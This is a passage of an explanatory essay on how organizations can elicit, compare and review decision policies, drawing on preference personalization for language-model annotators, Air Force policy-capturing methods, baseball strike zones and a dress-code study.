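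Some disagreements don't need a common answer. If a criterion affects only the person who holds it, that person can review it. The Community Alignment annotators disagreed most, by far, over whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight for this feature, which improved predictions of that person's later choices by up to 1.1 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after 16 conversations. They deliberately didn't personalize political content, because doing so could trap users in an echo chamber.

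Other criteria affect people who had no part in the decisions. Someone who wants help with a crime might still endorse the criterion "never refuse" after careful thought, but the potential victims don't vote on LMArena. A judge might sincerely endorse detaining defendants who look unkempt, but looking unkempt still wouldn't be a proper reason for detention, because the law sets the aims of bail. In both cases, whoever has the authority to set the rule and must answer for it should make the final decision. The people the rule affects should also take part, since they may notice harms that others overlook.

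The Air Force team fell short of this. Its members were experts and policy makers, mainly from two training offices, and Pina and colleagues don't mention any recruits. The personnel centre's classification and training branch wasn't involved either, although the team kept it informed. A recruit might have objected to how little interest counted compared with urgency.

Before a group reviews its policy, it helps to know whether its members share one. Air Force researchers developed a method to check this. It starts with a separate equation modeling each person's decisions, then repeatedly merges the two most similar policies into one equation until only one equation is left, recording how much accuracy falls with each merger. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the merged policies were really different.

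Houston describes a 1971 study of how students at the University of Northern Colorado rated their teachers. Merging the policies of seven schools and colleges reduced the variance explained by only 2.5 percentage points, so the researchers concluded that there was a single policy. By contrast, in a 1974 study that Houston also describes, psychology students, lawyers and police officers had many different policies for judging what counts as pornographic. The teaching study treated all the students in each college as one decision-maker, which would have hidden any disagreement within a college. Even so, developers can use the method to avoid asking people to review an average policy that describes none of them.

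Once the policies are separate, reviewers can see who disagrees about what, and whether a compromise is possible. A majority vote would be quicker, but it would give a large group's careless habits more influence than a small group's good reasons.

### Writing the rules first

An organization could avoid many of these difficulties by writing down what it wants and ignoring past decisions. In baseball, for example, the rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, as a rectangle. The zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the official one. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a robot umpire trained on those calls would reproduce the oval. A robot that follows the rulebook would call the official zone and be easier to build. If the league prefers the oval, it can change the rulebook.

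Most criteria are harder to write down than a rectangle, and even a simple rule can fail to do what its author intends. Houston gives the example of an instructor who wants three tests to count equally, so adds up the scores. Mary gets 30, 40 and 50, and Joe gets 50, 40 and 30, so both total 120. The mean on every test is 30, but the standard deviation is 4 on the first test and 12 on the third, so Joe's 50 on the first is far more unusual than Mary's 50 on the third. On a common scale, Joe averages 2.08 standard deviations above the mean and Mary averages 0.97. Adding the raw scores gave the third test the most influence because its scores were the most spread out.

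Written rules also leave doubtful cases open. In Balagopalan and colleagues' study of a dress code, people who judged violations directly were more lenient than the code would require, given how other people described the clothing. The researchers don't consider this an obvious error, noting that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting which facts they accept. The code's author might have wanted the leniency but not thought to mention it, just as someone writing rules for allocating kidneys might list "dependents" without saying whether a second dependent matters.

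An organization can therefore use rules and decisions to check each other. It could write its rules, have people decide a set of cases without consulting the rules, fit a model to the decisions, and send reviewers the cases where the rules and the model give different answers. Reviewers would then spend their time on the oval strike zone and the borderline skirt instead of the many cases where everyone agrees. They would probably keep the strike zone rule and correct the umpires, but they might add a line to the dress code saying that a skirt of doubtful length is allowed.
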